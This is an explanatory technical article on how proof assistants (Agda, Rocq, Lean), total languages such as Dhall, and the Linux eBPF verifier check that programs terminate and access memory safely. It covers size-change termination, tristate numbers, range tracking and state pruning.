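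The other general remedy, called well-founded recursion, keeps the original equation and adds a proof. The programmer names a measure, a natural number calculated from the arguments, and proves that it decreases at each recursive call. Here the measure is m, and the proof is that m − n is less than m whenever n is at least 1 and no greater than m. A natural number cannot decrease forever, so the calls must end.

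Sometimes a different data structure makes either remedy unnecessary. Quicksort divides a list into the items below and above a chosen item and sorts each group. The checker rejects it because the two groups are newly built lists. Treesort first arranges the items in a tree and then recurses on the branches, which the checker accepts because they are parts of the tree. According to Turner, every version of quicksort has a matching treesort that makes exactly the same comparisons. Treesort doesn't need the list of n² elements that Mitchell described as a workaround.

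### What Agda, Rocq and Lean check

Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are languages for writing programs together with proofs about them. An infinite loop could serve as a "proof" of anything, so all three check recursive definitions for termination before accepting them.

Agda accepts only recursion that it can mechanically prove terminating, according to Agda's *Termination Checking*, a page of its manual. Its checker builds on foetus, a program that Abel and Altenkirch presented in *A Predicative Analysis of Structural Recursion*, and on the "size-change principle" that Lee, Jones and Ben-Amram published in 2001. One function it accepts is a version of Ackermann's:

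`ack 0 m = m + 1`
`ack (n + 1) 0 = ack n 1`
`ack (n + 1) (m + 1) = ack n (ack (n + 1) m)`

In every call, either the first argument shrinks, or it stays the same and the second one shrinks. The second argument can grow enormously whenever the first shrinks, but the first can shrink only a finite number of times. In an endless run, the second would then have to shrink forever, which is impossible. The size-change principle generalises this reasoning. The checker records which arguments shrink and which stay the same in each call, then combines the records to cover longer sequences of calls. It accepts the program if every endless sequence would make some argument shrink endlessly. Otherwise, it reports the problematic sequence to the programmer.

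Agda accepts this function almost instantly, but ack 4 2 is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3, a number with 19,729 digits, and the program computes it by repeatedly adding 1.

By default Rocq allows only structural recursion, as Pennings explains in *Well-founded recursion in Rocq* (2025). Besides comparing patterns, Rocq checks the functions that a definition uses. Suppose a variant of division takes m apart as k + 1 and calls itself on k − n. Rocq can accept it if the definition of subtraction makes clear that k − n is always k or a part of k. When the first number reaches 0, subtraction can return either that number itself or a new 0. Both versions give the same answers, but Rocq can accept the division only with the first. For harder functions, the programmer can name a measure. *Program*, a chapter of an older Rocq manual, gives the example of a halving function that calls itself on n − 2, with n as the measure.

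*Recursive Definitions in Lean* (Breitner, 2025) explains that Lean's logic has no recursive functions, so Lean has to translate every recursive definition into something the logic does contain. If the programmer gives no instructions, Lean tries structural recursion on each parameter in turn, then searches for a measure that decreases at every call.

*構造的再帰(Structural Recursion)*, a Japanese translation of part of the Lean manual, includes a case where both attempts fail. The function lists the numbers below n in descending order. It tests whether n equals 0 and, if not, puts n − 1 on the list and calls itself on n − 1. Structural recursion fails because the function doesn't use pattern matching to take n apart. The search for a measure leaves one goal unproved, n − 1 < n. The proof can use the fact that n is not 0, and needs it because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero,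 so 0 − 1 is 0. According to the error message, the programmer can prove the goal, name another measure, or supply a method for finding the proof.

Lean translates the recursion away, so its kernel, the small program that checks every proof, can check the result without relying on the search. In Agda and Rocq, the termination checker is part of the trusted base, and errors in both checkers have allowed proofs of false statements.

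Proofs of termination need not slow a program down. Lean's compiler works from the recursive definition as the programmer wrote it, so the proof has no effect on the compiled code. It does make it harder to prove other things about the function. *Well Founded Recursion*, another part of the Lean manual, warns that Lean typically can't unfold such functions by plain computation inside its logic. Lean instead proves the defining equations as theorems, which later proofs have to cite.

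Some languages use the same check without a full proof system. Bosatsu requires every loop to have either a structurally decreasing argument or explicit fuel, which is a countdown like k in the division example. The Flix compiler checks only the functions that the programmer marks `@Terminates`, as Flix's *Termination Checking* describes.

### The missing interpreter

A total language cannot express its own interpreter. If it could, it could also express the function f described earlier, which runs the n-th program on the input n and adds one. The output of f on its own number would then have to be one greater than itself. An unrestricted language can express f without contradiction because f runs forever when given its own number, as loop 0 does.

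McBride (2003), in *on termination*, a message to a Haskell mailing list, points out that for any total language, one can build a larger total language that includes an interpreter for it. The larger language lacks an interpreter for itself, so no total language is the largest. Turner considered this tolerable because each language in such a series can interpret the ones below it. The theorem also does not prevent a total language's compiler from being written in the language itself, because a compiler translates programs without running them.

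The argument depends on using the number n as both a program's code and that program's input. In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) avoided the argument and wrote an interpreter for F-omega, a total language with an elaborate type system, in F-omega itself. They gave a program's code a type that depends on the program's type, and type checking excludes the construction that applies a program to its own code.

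How much this achieves depends on what counts as an interpreter. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Bauer (2016) showed that practically any total language with numbers and pairs satisfies Brown and Palsberg's definition. A program's code can be a pair of an identifying number and the already evaluated program, so the "interpreter" only has to return the second half. Bauer called this an abuse of the definition and asked for a better one. In *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, Ding and Zhang (2024) considered interpreters closer to those programmers use, which take any source text and report an error if its types are wrong. All codes then have the same type, and the contradiction returns if the language can also join the code of a function to the code of its input.

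The old limit therefore still applies to working programmers, and the practical way around it is again a countdown. Greg Brown's *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* presents a program written in System T, Gödel's simple total language of 1958. The program simplifies System T programs for as long as its countdown, called fuel, lasts.

### Programs that grow when they must be total

Turner estimated that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write are already structurally recursive, and conjectured that the rest could be rewritten that way with no loss of speed. He admits that Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers is awkward to write this way. Its simplest form repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so neither number shrinks at every step, although their sum does.

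*Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) uses the same algorithm to argue that totality can make programs slower. In System T, a recursive call can only go from a number to the one just below it, so the programmer has to add a counter that goes down by one each time, which slows the program. In languages that keep the proof separate from the code, such as Lean, the programmer can avoid the counter by using a measure such as the sum of the two numbers.

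The post also describes a limit that better language design cannot remove, which Manuel Blum proved in 1967. For any total language and any factor, however large, some function's shortest program in that language is at least that many times as long as its shortest program in an unrestricted language.

The proof uses the interpreter again. For a huge number N, the total language has only finitely many programs that have at most N characters and compute functions on numbers. List them as p₀ to pₖ. Let F(i) be 1 + pᵢ(i) for i from 0 to k, and 0 for every larger i. F differs from each pᵢ on input i, so no program of N characters or fewer computes it. The total language can still express F, because a finite table of values is enough. In an unrestricted language, a short program can generate the list, interpret the i-th program on input i, and add 1. It has to contain an interpreter for the total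 language, which might take a million characters, and a formula for N, which can be as short as 10^(10^100). Increasing N makes the gap between the two program lengths arbitrarily large.

F is an artificial function, and the theorem does not imply that such cases arise in practice. The post concedes this but holds that the difficulty also has natural examples. Its explanation is that a total program must include an argument that it terminates, which can be long. An unrestricted program can omit that argument, and its author may never have had one.

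### Recursion as a request

In *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, McBride argues that total languages do not give up Turing completeness, though their advocates often say they do. A total program can describe a general recursive function without running it, by treating each recursive call as a request to something outside the program.

In this style, the first version of division returns either an answer or a request with instructions for using the reply. For 7 divided by 2, it returns the request "5 divided by 2" and the instruction to add 1 to the reply. Producing these takes one finite step, even for division by zero, so a total language accepts the program. McBride represents a Turing machine in the same way. If the machine has halted, the program returns its state. Otherwise, it requests the result of running the machine from its next state.

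Somebody still has to decide what to do with the requests, and McBride sets out several ways:

- A "petrol-driven" engine expands the recursion a given number of times and returns either an answer or a report that it has run out. More petrol can turn a failure into an answer but never changes an answer.
- A delayed computation pauses regularly and lets its environment choose whether to continue. This is codata, so it can go on forever. McBride describes it as a promise to obey control-C, the keys that interrupt a program.
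- The programmer can prove that the chain of requests ends for every input. The function then becomes an ordinary total one, and a compiler can translate it exactly as if the programmer had written the recursion directly.

The first method amounts to gas. McBride argues that a total language can do the same things as an unrestricted one, and that "the difference is in what you can promise". A function that might run out of petrol has a type that allows for failure, so any code that uses it has to handle that case. This argument is consistent with the theorems about interpreters and program size, which concern functions guaranteed to return an answer for every input. It leaves the unproved part of the computation to whoever supplies the petrol or keeps pressing "continue", and the checker can't determine how long that person will wait.

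### Dhall

Dhall is a language for writing configuration files, which tell other software how to behave. Long configurations usually contain repetition, and Dhall lets people replace it with functions, which the interpreter evaluates to plain settings.

Dhall's creator published Ackermann's function in Haskell for All to stall the interpreter. A tighter restriction on the language would give more information about running time. Meyer and Ritchie (1967) studied programs in which each loop's number of rounds is fixed before the loop begins, and tried to make precise the idea that such a program's complexity is apparent from its text. How deeply the loops are nested limits the running time. If no loop is inside another, the running time grows at most in proportion to the input numbers, but two levels of loops allow repeated doubling. Ackermann's function grows faster than the bound at any depth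 of nesting. Dhall can express it because a Dhall loop can build up functions as well as numbers.

Dhall's creator gives a partly social reason for advertising the language's totality. People who object to using general-purpose languages for configuration tend to say that configuration files should not be Turing complete. According to the creator's post, they usually want files without arbitrary side effects, needless indirection or crashes, and a language can meet these wishes without being total. Describing Dhall as "not Turing-complete" is a way to show them that its designers share their values.

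Totality does have technical uses in Dhall. The type checker can evaluate functions while checking a file without risking an endless loop. For example, a package author can include a test that the "greater than" function returns false when it compares n with itself, and in simple cases like this the checker confirms it for every n at once. Checking also has to be fast, which totality does not guarantee. Ordinary files had been slow enough to need optimization, and in a review of 2019 on the same blog, the creator reported dramatic speed improvements, driven by users with very large configurations and by an editing tool that needed immediate responses.

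In *Config languages (and Dhall)*, a forum discussion from April 2026, one user complains that Dhall's bans on recursion and on comparing text severely limit what the language can do.

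## How the eBPF verifier proves memory accesses safe

eBPF programs handle memory addresses directly, so the verifier has to prove that they finish and that every read and write will stay within permitted memory, whatever the input. A program in a total functional language cannot write to the wrong place in memory, because the language gives it no addresses.

eBPF is the instruction set of an imaginary 64-bit processor with eleven registers, r0 to r10. Programs written for it add functions to the kernel without any change to the kernel's own source code. Companies use them to distribute traffic among servers, fend off floods of malicious packets and control access, according to Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues, in *Verifying the Verifier*. Administrators also use them to trace what a busy system is doing.

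### From source code to the kernel

A programmer usually writes an eBPF program in C, and a compiler translates it into bytecode, a compact list of eBPF instructions. As *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes, an ordinary program then passes the bytecode to the kernel through a system call, and the verifier analyses it. If the verifier accepts the bytecode, a second compiler, inside the kernel, turns it into machine code for the computer's processor. The kernel then attaches the machine code to a hook, a point in its own operation where the program will run, such as when a packet arrives or when any process makes a system call.

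eBPF Docs' *Verifier* explains that a program needs no slow run-time checks once it has passed verification, so it runs at the processor's native speed. When the packet filter of 1993 ran, the kernel compared every packet load with the packet's length. An eBPF programmer instead writes that comparison into the program, and the verifier proves that it comes before the load and covers all the bytes the load will touch.

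An accepted program should finish, access only the memory it is allowed to use, never read uninitialised memory, and release any lock it takes. It should also not crash the kernel or leak privileged data. The exact rules depend on the type of program. For example, tracing programs may read other kernel memory through certain helpers, but loading them requires root privileges.

The verifier doesn't check that a program does what its author intended, so a firewall that drops every packet can pass. It checks that a program calls helper functions with valid arguments, but the kernel's developers have to make sure that the helpers are safe when given those arguments. The safety guarantee also depends on the verifier being correct, and bugs in it have let attackers read and write kernel memory.

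### The record for each register

The verifier uses abstract interpretation. It keeps a description of the values each register could hold and updates it after every instruction. The description has to be compact. Yu calculates in *Making Sense of Tristate Numbers (tnum)* that using one bit for each possible value of a 64-bit register would take 2³¹ gigabytes per register.

Each description starts with a type. Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* lists about a dozen, of which these matter most here:

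| Type | What the register holds | What the program may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Uninitialised | nothing yet | write to it, but not read it |
| Scalar | a number | calculate with it, but not use it as an address |
| Context pointer | the address of the data that the kernel passes to the program | read or write certain fields |
| Stack pointer | an address in the program's own scratch memory | write there, and read back what it has written |
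| Packet pointer | an address in a network packet | read bytes that it has compared with the packet's end |
| Map value or null | the result of a table lookup that may have failed | compare it with null |
| Map value | the address of an entry in a table | read and write within the entry |

When a program starts, r1 holds the context pointer and r10 holds the stack pointer. If an instruction copies r1 into r2, the verifier gives r2 the same pointer type. If an instruction adds r1 to itself, the verifier treats the result as a scalar, because the sum of two addresses isn't a meaningful address. If a program begins by copying r2, the verifier rejects it with the error "R2 !read_ok", because r2 has no value yet.

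A program can also move a pointer away from its starting address. The verifier records the distance in two parts, a fixed offset for constants the program has added and a variable offset for numbers whose exact value depends on the input. It describes the variable offset by a range and a tnum, as it does an ordinary number. To approve a read of n bytes from a buffer, the verifier must prove that the smallest possible offset is not negative and that the largest possible offset plus n does not exceed the buffer's size.

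### Ranges

A range consists of the smallest and largest values a register could hold. To add two registers, the verifier adds the two minimums and the two maximums. If one register lies between 2 and 6 and the other between 10 and 12, the sum lies between 12 and 18. When the sum could exceed 64 bits and wrap around, the verifier described in *Verifying the Verifier* records the full range, from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1.

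The same bits can stand for different numbers in different instructions. Sixty-four 1s represent −1 in an instruction that works with signed numbers and 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 in one that works with unsigned numbers. Some instructions also use only the lower 32 bits. For years the verifier therefore kept four ranges for each register, a signed and an unsigned range for the full 64 bits and another pair for the lower 32.

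The kernel commit *bpf: representation and basic operations on circular numbers* (Zingerman, 2026) introduced a single form for signed and unsigned ranges. Its header comment, which the kernel-testing service syzbot (2026) reproduces, compares the 32-bit numbers to a clock face with 0 at twelve o'clock, positive numbers on the right and negative numbers on the left. A range is an arc on this clock. The numbers from −1 to 1 form a short arc across the top, but a pair of unsigned limits can include them only by running from 0 to 4,294,967,295, which covers every 32-bit number. According to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/cnum_defs.h* (2026), a companion commit replaced the old pairs of limits with these arcs.

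### Tristate numbers

Ranges are poor at describing operations on individual bits. A program that needs an offset divisible by four can clear the last two bits of a number, but a range of 0 to 12 still includes values such as 5 and 7, which are not divisible by four. The verifier therefore also keeps a tristate number, or tnum, which records whether each bit is 0, 1 or unknown.

A tnum consists of two 64-bit words, a value and a mask:

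| Bit of the value | Bit of the mask | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | known to be 0 |
| 1 | 0 | known to be 1 |
| 0 | 1 | unknown |
| 1 | 1 | not allowed |

If x marks an unknown bit, the tnum 01x0 has the value 0100 and the mask 0010, and represents the numbers 4 and 6. A number belongs to a tnum exactly when clearing the number's masked bits gives the value. The smallest member is the value, and the largest is the value with all the masked bits set to 1.

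Many sets of numbers have no exact tnum. The numbers 1 and 2, in binary 01 and 10, differ in both bits, so the best tnum for them is xx, which also admits 0 and 3. The verifier remains sound as long as the tnum includes every number that could occur, but the extra numbers may prevent it from proving that a safe memory access is safe.

The rule for a bitwise AND follows from looking at one bit at a time. The resulting bit is certainly 1 if both inputs are certainly 1, certainly 0 if either input is certainly 0, and otherwise unknown. Addition is harder because one unknown bit can produce a carry that changes the bits to its left. Processing the bits one by one would be slow, so the kernel works on whole words. The source file in the Linux kernel amounts to the following, where a and b are the two tnums:

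- lowest = value(a) + value(b)
- highest = lowest + mask(a) + mask(b)
- unknown = (lowest XOR highest) OR mask(a) OR mask(b)
- the result has the mask "unknown", and its value is "lowest" with the unknown bits cleared

The lowest sum sets every unknown bit to 0, and the highest sets every unknown bit to 1. XOR marks the bits where these two sums differ, which catches the effect of carries. The masks of a and b must also be included, because a bit can be unknown even when the two sums agree on it. For example, if a and b are each a single unknown bit, the lowest sum is 00 and the highest is 10. Both end in 0, but the sum can also be 01.

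Suppose a program reads a byte from a packet, ANDs it with 0x0c (12, or 1100 in binary), adds 1, and uses the result as an offset into a 16-byte buffer.

| After this step | Value | Mask | Possible numbers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read a byte | 0 | 0xff | 0 to 255 | 0 to 255 |
| AND with 0x0c | 0 | 0x0c | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 0 to 12 |
| add 1 | 1 | 0x0c | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 1 to 13 |

In the last step, the lowest sum is 0 + 1 = 1, and the highest is 1 + 12 = 13. In binary these are 0001 and 1101. They differ in the bits worth 4 and 8, so "unknown" is 0x0c, and clearing those bits from the lowest sum leaves 1. The largest possible offset is 13 and the buffer's last byte is number 15, so the verifier accepts a one-byte read. It would reject a four-byte read, which could touch byte 16.

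The verifier could have made that decision from the range alone. It needs the tnum when the program has to respect alignment, the rule that a four-byte read should start at a multiple of four. Before the program adds 1, the tnum proves that the offset ends in two 0 bits and is therefore a multiple of four, which the range from 0 to 12 cannot show.

Carries can also destroy most of what a tnum records. Kernel documentation gives the example of an unknown byte ORed with 0x40, which forces one bit to 1. Adding 1 to the result could carry into the ninth bit, so the tnum then has nine unknown bits and admits everything from 0 to 511. The range is much tighter here, at 65 to 256. *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* (Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues, 2021) describes a worse case, adding a number whose bits are all 1 to a number that is either 0 or 1. The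 sum is either all 1s or all 0s, but the tnum marks every bit as unknown.

The kernel's addition takes the same few machine instructions for any inputs. *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* proved that no other method could give a tighter tnum without losing a possible sum. The older multiplication algorithm was less precise. When multiplying 3 by a number that is either 1 or 3 (11 by x1 in binary), it treated the second partial product as two independent unknown bits and arrived at xxx1, which admits every odd number up to 15. Those two bits are copies of a single unknown bit, so they are either both 0 or both 1. The algorithm in *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (Edamana, Kurur and Cheramangalath, 2026) works out both cases and combines them. This gives x0x1, which stands for 1, 3, 9 and 11, while the true results are 3 and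 9. For 8-bit numbers, it finds the tightest possible tnum in 76% of cases, against 22% for its predecessor. Linux has used the new algorithm since version 6.18.

### What a comparison adds

Most of the verifier's useful information comes from the program's tests. Suppose register r3 lies between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it exceeds 20. The verifier follows both outcomes separately, with r3 between 21 and 30 in one and between 10 and 20 in the other. If r2 is a copy of r3, the verifier narrows its range too. When the recorded values determine the result of a test, the verifier follows only the outcome that can occur.

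The verifier can combine signed and unsigned comparisons of the same number to narrow its range. If an unsigned comparison shows that the number is below 8, it cannot be negative, because negative numbers are very large when read as unsigned. If a signed comparison then shows that it is above 4, it must be 5, 6 or 7, whether read as signed or unsigned.

After each arithmetic instruction or comparison, the verifier also uses the range and the tnum to tighten each other. The range cannot go below the tnum's smallest member or above its largest, and any leading bits that the two ends of the range share must be known bits of the tnum. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a register with the range 2 to 6 and the tnum 01x0. The tnum's smallest member is 4, so the range becomes 4 to 6.

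This exchange uses only the smallest and largest possible values, so it can miss gaps between them. A register with the range 10 to 14 and the tnum 1x0x can only hold 12 or 13, because the tnum's members are 8, 9, 12 and 13. The verifier lowers the upper limit to 13 but leaves the lower limit at 10, because the tnum's smallest member is 8. The ends of the new range, 1010 and 1101 in binary, share only their first bit, which the tnum already records, so the process stops.

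Such gaps have affected real programs. A kernel commit by Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer, includes a verifier log for part of Cilium, a widely used networking system. One register could hold only 3,584 or 3,840, and the program tested for each in turn. After both tests failed, no possible value remained, but the verifier still recorded a range of 3,585 to 3,839 and continued its analysis. When it tried to tighten this range with the tnum, it computed a minimum greater than the maximum.

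In that situation, the verifier used to reset the register to "any value" and keep checking a path that no run could take. It might then reject the program for an unsafe access on that path. The 2026 paper by Vishwanathan and colleagues reports an outage in which valid Cilium programs failed to load after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost connectivity.

The proposed remedy is a function that directly computes a tnum's next member above a given number. In the Cilium case, the next member above 3,585 is 3,840, which lies outside the remaining range, so the path is impossible. Linux has adopted the function, and a commit added to the development version in November 2026 makes the verifier abandon a path when the range and tnum share no numbers.

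### Pointers that need a test first

eBPF programs store data in maps, which are tables that persist between runs. A lookup returns either the address of an entry or null, a zero address that signals failure. The verifier gives the result the type "map value or null" and rejects any attempt to read or write through it. Once the program has compared the result with null, the type becomes "map value" on the path where the lookup succeeded. On the other path, the register holds the number 0, and the verifier rejects any use of it as an address.

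All copies of the pointer carry the same identifying number. When a program tests one copy, the verifier changes the type of all of them, so the program can then use another copy. The verifier also uses these numbers to track sockets, the kernel's records of network connections. A program that looks up a socket has to test the result and later release the socket. If the program ends without doing so, the verifier reports an unreleased reference and the instruction that created it.

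Packets need a different test because their length varies. The context contains the addresses where the packet's data begins and ends. A typical program adds 14, the length of an Ethernet header in bytes, to the start address and exits if the result is past the end. On the path where the program continues, the verifier records that the first 14 bytes are safe to read. A two-byte read at offset 12 touches bytes 12 and 13, so the verifier allows it.

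The next header's position may depend on the packet's contents. If the program adds a number from the packet to its pointer, the verifier assigns the pointer a new identifier and treats no bytes as safe to access through it until the program again compares it with the end of the packet. The verifier disregards this comparison if the added number could need more than 16 bits, because a very large number might wrap the pointer past the top of memory to an address before the packet, where it would still pass.

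The verifier uses tnums to check alignment. On most systems, a packet begins two bytes after a multiple of four. The program adds 14 to skip the Ethernet header, which brings the address to a multiple of four, and then adds four times a length field to skip the next header. Any multiple of four ends in two 0 bits, so the verifier can prove that the new address is still a multiple of four, whatever the field's value.

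### Calls to helpers

Each helper's declaration gives the types of its arguments and result. At a call, the verifier checks the argument registers, r1 to r5, against the declaration. The map lookup helper, for instance, requires a map and the address of a key. If a program passes the address of eight bytes of its stack that it has never written, the verifier reports an invalid indirect read from the stack. It would reject a direct read of those bytes for the same reason, and the declaration lets it apply the rule to the call without examining the helper's code.

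After a helper call, r0 has the helper's declared return type, r1 to r5 become unreadable, and r6 to r9 keep their contents. Socket filters and tracing programs are allowed to call different sets of helpers. The kernel also exposes some of its ordinary functions to eBPF programs, and the verifier checks calls to them against type information included in the kernel.

Some helpers write into memory that the caller provides. Their declarations pair an address with a length, and the verifier must prove that the helper stays inside the buffer even when the offset and length are both at their maximums, which it takes from separate registers.

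### A safe program that the verifier rejects

Cai and colleagues show the consequence with a program that writes two stack traces, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. A stack trace lists the functions that were active at one moment. The helper `bpf_get_stack` writes a trace up to a given length and returns the number of bytes written, or a negative number if it fails.

The program first calls the helper with the start of the buffer and a limit of 800 bytes. It stores the result as `usize` and stops if `usize` is negative. It then calls the helper again to write the second trace at offset `usize`, with a limit of 800 − `usize` bytes, the space left.

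If the first trace takes 300 bytes, the second starts at byte 300 and may take 500. If the first takes 800, the second may take none. In general the second write ends no later than

`usize` + (800 − `usize`) = 800,

so the program is safe.

The verifier records that the offset lies between 0 and 800. It subtracts that range from 800 to get the range of the length, which is also 0 to 800. Both ranges are correct, but the verifier checks the call by adding the two maximums. It gets 1,600 and rejects the program because the buffer has only 800 bytes.

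More precise ranges would not help, because the offset and the length can each be 800, though not in the same run. If `usize` can be any whole number from 0 to 800, only 801 pairs of offset and length are possible, but the two separate ranges allow 641,601. Tnums have the same weakness, since each describes one register.

The Linux kernel includes this program among its tests, with a comment that explains the problem and a workaround. The test makes the buffer twice as large as necessary. The verifier then accepts the second call because the 1,600 bytes it allows for fit in the buffer, although the program never uses the second half. According to the comment, this is acceptable because the map has only one entry, and it is better than contorting the C code. For a large table of such buffers, the workaround would double the memory.

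Other programs run into the same problem. In a kernel mailing list discussion of about 1,500 verification failures, Starovoitov pointed to a case where a string starts at a variable position in a buffer and may fill the rest of it, the same pattern as in the stack-trace program. Sun (2025), who had collected the failures, replied that some of the others also came from the verifier's weak tracking of relationships between registers.

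Long-established methods of program analysis can record relationships such as "these two numbers add up to 800". Cai and colleagues consider these methods impractical inside the kernel because they take too long and need too much additional code. The verifier has tracked one simple relationship, in which one register equals another plus a constant. If j is i − 1 and a test shows that i lies between 1 and 3, the verifier can conclude that j lies between 0 and 2. The length in the stack-trace program does not fit this form, because it falls as the offset rises.

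In November 2026 the Linux kernel's developers began to replace this mechanism with scalar evolution, a compiler technique that expresses a register as a formula over other registers. The development version now uses these formulas to narrow the ranges of related registers after a comparison. Narrowing alone cannot get the stack-trace program accepted, because its ranges are already exact. The verifier would also have to add the two formulas when it checks the helper call, so that `usize` cancels out, or accept a proof from outside the kernel that the sum never exceeds 800.

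## How the eBPF verifier covers every path within a fixed budget

Following both outcomes of every test separately soon takes a lot of computation, because each independent `if` doubles the number of paths, a problem called path explosion. One `if` gives two paths, two give four, and twenty give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

Suppose each of the twenty tests only decides whether to skip the next instruction, so the program has 41 instructions including a final exit. The verifier follows one path to the exit, then returns to the most recent test with an untried outcome and continues from there. It never repeats the instructions before that test, but without a shortcut it would still process 3 × 2²⁰ − 2 = 3,145,726 instructions. Its limit is one million, so without the shortcut it would accept a program with eighteen such tests and reject one with nineteen.

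### State pruning

State pruning lets the verifier skip a path when an earlier state, already found safe, covers the current one. In *Making Sense of State Pruning*, Tardy and Chaignon (2025) estimate that pruning makes up around 15% of the verifier and say it includes many rules of thumb that developers have tuned by trial and error for a decade.

A state is everything the verifier has recorded at one moment: its position in the program and its descriptions of the registers and the stack. Before the main analysis, the verifier marks certain instructions as pruning points. According to LWN's *Weekly Edition for December 25, 2025*, these include conditional jumps, the instructions they lead to, and function calls. The slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference talk by Tardy and Chaignon use a program of six instructions, in which instruction 2 may jump to instruction 4:

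1. The verifier walks instructions 1 and 2, saves its state at 2, and puts the jump on a list for later.
2. It walks instruction 3, saves its state on reaching 4, and continues to the exit at 6.
3. It takes the jump off the list and resumes at instruction 4, with the registers as they were at the jump.
4. It compares this state with the one it saved at 4. If the saved state covers the new one, the verifier stops there.

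The verifier has then walked six instructions instead of nine. In the program with twenty tests, it would walk a few dozen instructions instead of three million if every comparison succeeded.

A saved state covers the current one if it allows every value that the current state allows. Anything the program could do from the current state, it could also do from the saved one, which the verifier has already found safe. If register r1 was between 0 and 10 in the saved state and is now 0, the verifier can stop checking this path. If r1 was 0 in the saved state and is now between 0 and 10, the verifier has to continue, because it has not checked the values from 1 to 10.

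Another example from the slides shows a comparison that fails. Register r10 holds the address of the upper end of the stack:

```
4: r6 = r10
5: if r0 == 0 goto 7
6: r6 = r6 - 8
7: r7 = 42
8: r0 = the eight bytes at r6 - 8
9: exit
```

The verifier first follows the path through instruction 6, so at instruction 7 it saves a state in which r6 is eight bytes below r10. On the other path, r6 still equals r10 at that point. The saved state does not cover this case, so the verifier checks the last three instructions again.

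Skipping them would be unsound. If instruction 8 read from r6 itself instead of eight bytes below it, the first path would still be safe, but the second would read past the end of the stack. A verifier that pruned at instruction 7 would accept this unsafe program.

Adding `r6 = r10` just before the read makes pruning safe. Both paths then overwrite r6 before using it, so the difference in r6 at instruction 7 has no effect. The verifier stops there on the second path and logs "from 5 to 7: safe". It processes 12 instructions in total, instead of 15 without pruning.

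### Comparing only what matters

The verifier can prune in the last example because it has worked out which registers are live, meaning that the program will read their present values later. It does this before the main analysis by going backwards from each read to the preceding write. However, a program can calculate the stack address it reads, so the verifier has to track the use of stack slots during the main analysis.

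Even a live value may not matter to safety. Suppose one path leaves 1 in a register and another leaves 2. If the program only stores the number in a map, any number would be safe, but if it uses the number as an array index, the verifier has to know its range.

When a safety check depends on a number, the verifier marks that number as "precise" and goes back through the earlier instructions to mark everything that contributed to it. If r3 is marked, an instruction that adds r4 to r3 extends the mark to r4, and one that sets r3 to a constant ends the search for r3. In later comparisons, the verifier ignores differences between unmarked numbers. The kernel developer Edward Cree explains in *Comments on "Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel"* (2019) that the verifier calculates the ranges of unmarked numbers too, and that the marks affect only pruning. A missing mark could make the verifier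 skip an unsafe path.

More exact tracking can increase the verifier's work, because states that record more detail match less often. When Starovoitov made the verifier remember constants that programs stored on the stack, programs from Cilium took more work to check. The "precise" marks he introduced in the same series of patches removed the slowdown.

Saving a state also takes memory. Typical programs have a pruning point about every four instructions, so the verifier normally saves a new state only after at least two jumps and eight instructions since the last save. In Starovoitov's tests, this rule cut the verifier's memory use by up to half and made it about 20% faster.

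### The instruction budget

Pruning may not help, since a program's states may never cover one another. The verifier then relies on its limit of one million processed instructions. Developers call the number of instructions processed the program's complexity (Chaignon, writing as pchaigno, 2025). An instruction that the verifier processes on a thousand paths counts a thousand times.

The budget limits how long a user can keep the kernel busy checking a program. When Starovoitov set it at one million instructions in 2019, a typical machine could process that many in a tenth of a second. Before the speed improvements made around then, a specially written program could occupy the verifier for several seconds. The verifier rejects a program when the budget runs out, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that it found a fault.

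A program's length is a poor guide to whether it will fit within the verifier's budget. In *BPF verifier*, a small public demonstration, viveksb007 (2026) compiled the same source code in two ways. When the compiler copied a function's body into the code that called it, the program had 38 instructions, and the verifier rejected it after processing 1,000,001. With the function kept separate, the program had 43 instructions, and the verifier accepted it after processing 6,742.

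### Loops since Linux 5.3

Until 2019 the verifier rejected every loop, so programmers had the compiler write out the loop body once for each iteration. Linux 5.3 began to accept ordinary loops from privileged users. The verifier checks them one iteration at a time. If a loop counts from 0 to 99, the verifier tracks the counter's exact value in each iteration, so the test at the end has only one possible outcome each time, and the verifier leaves the loop after 100 iterations.

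Loops complicate pruning because the verifier can return to an instruction before it has finished checking the state it saved there. If it pruned the path at that point, it could approve an endless loop. Each saved state therefore includes a count of the branches still to be explored from it, and the verifier prunes only when this count is zero.

If the count is above zero and the new state is identical to the saved one, the program has returned to the same place with nothing changed and could loop forever. The verifier reports "infinite loop detected" and rejects it. This happens, for example, when a programmer forgets to increase a loop's counter. The states have to be identical because a loop can make progress while its values stay within a range that an earlier state allowed.

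Some endless loops never repeat a state, for example because a counter unrelated to the exit test keeps rising. The budget stops the verifier in those cases, as it does for loops that would finish but take too many iterations. If a loop body has 150 instructions, 100 iterations use 15,000 of the one-million-instruction budget. At 10,000 iterations the loop would use 1.5 million, so the verifier rejects the program during iteration 6,667. A loop with a two-instruction body could run 10,000 times and use only 20,000.

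Tests inside the loop make the verifier's work grow faster with the number of rounds. Suppose a program loops through n bytes, counts the colons, and later uses the count as an array index. The count then affects safety, and after i rounds it can be anything from 0 to i. Even if the verifier skips every repeated combination of position and count, it must still check n(n + 1)/2 combinations, or 5,050 for 100 bytes and about 50 million for 10,000.

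*SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) presents a prototype that checks all iterations of a loop together. For a loop that counts to 1,000, the prototype first works out that the counter rises by one each time. The verifier then checks the loop body with the counter anywhere from 0 to 999, which takes two visits instead of 1,000.

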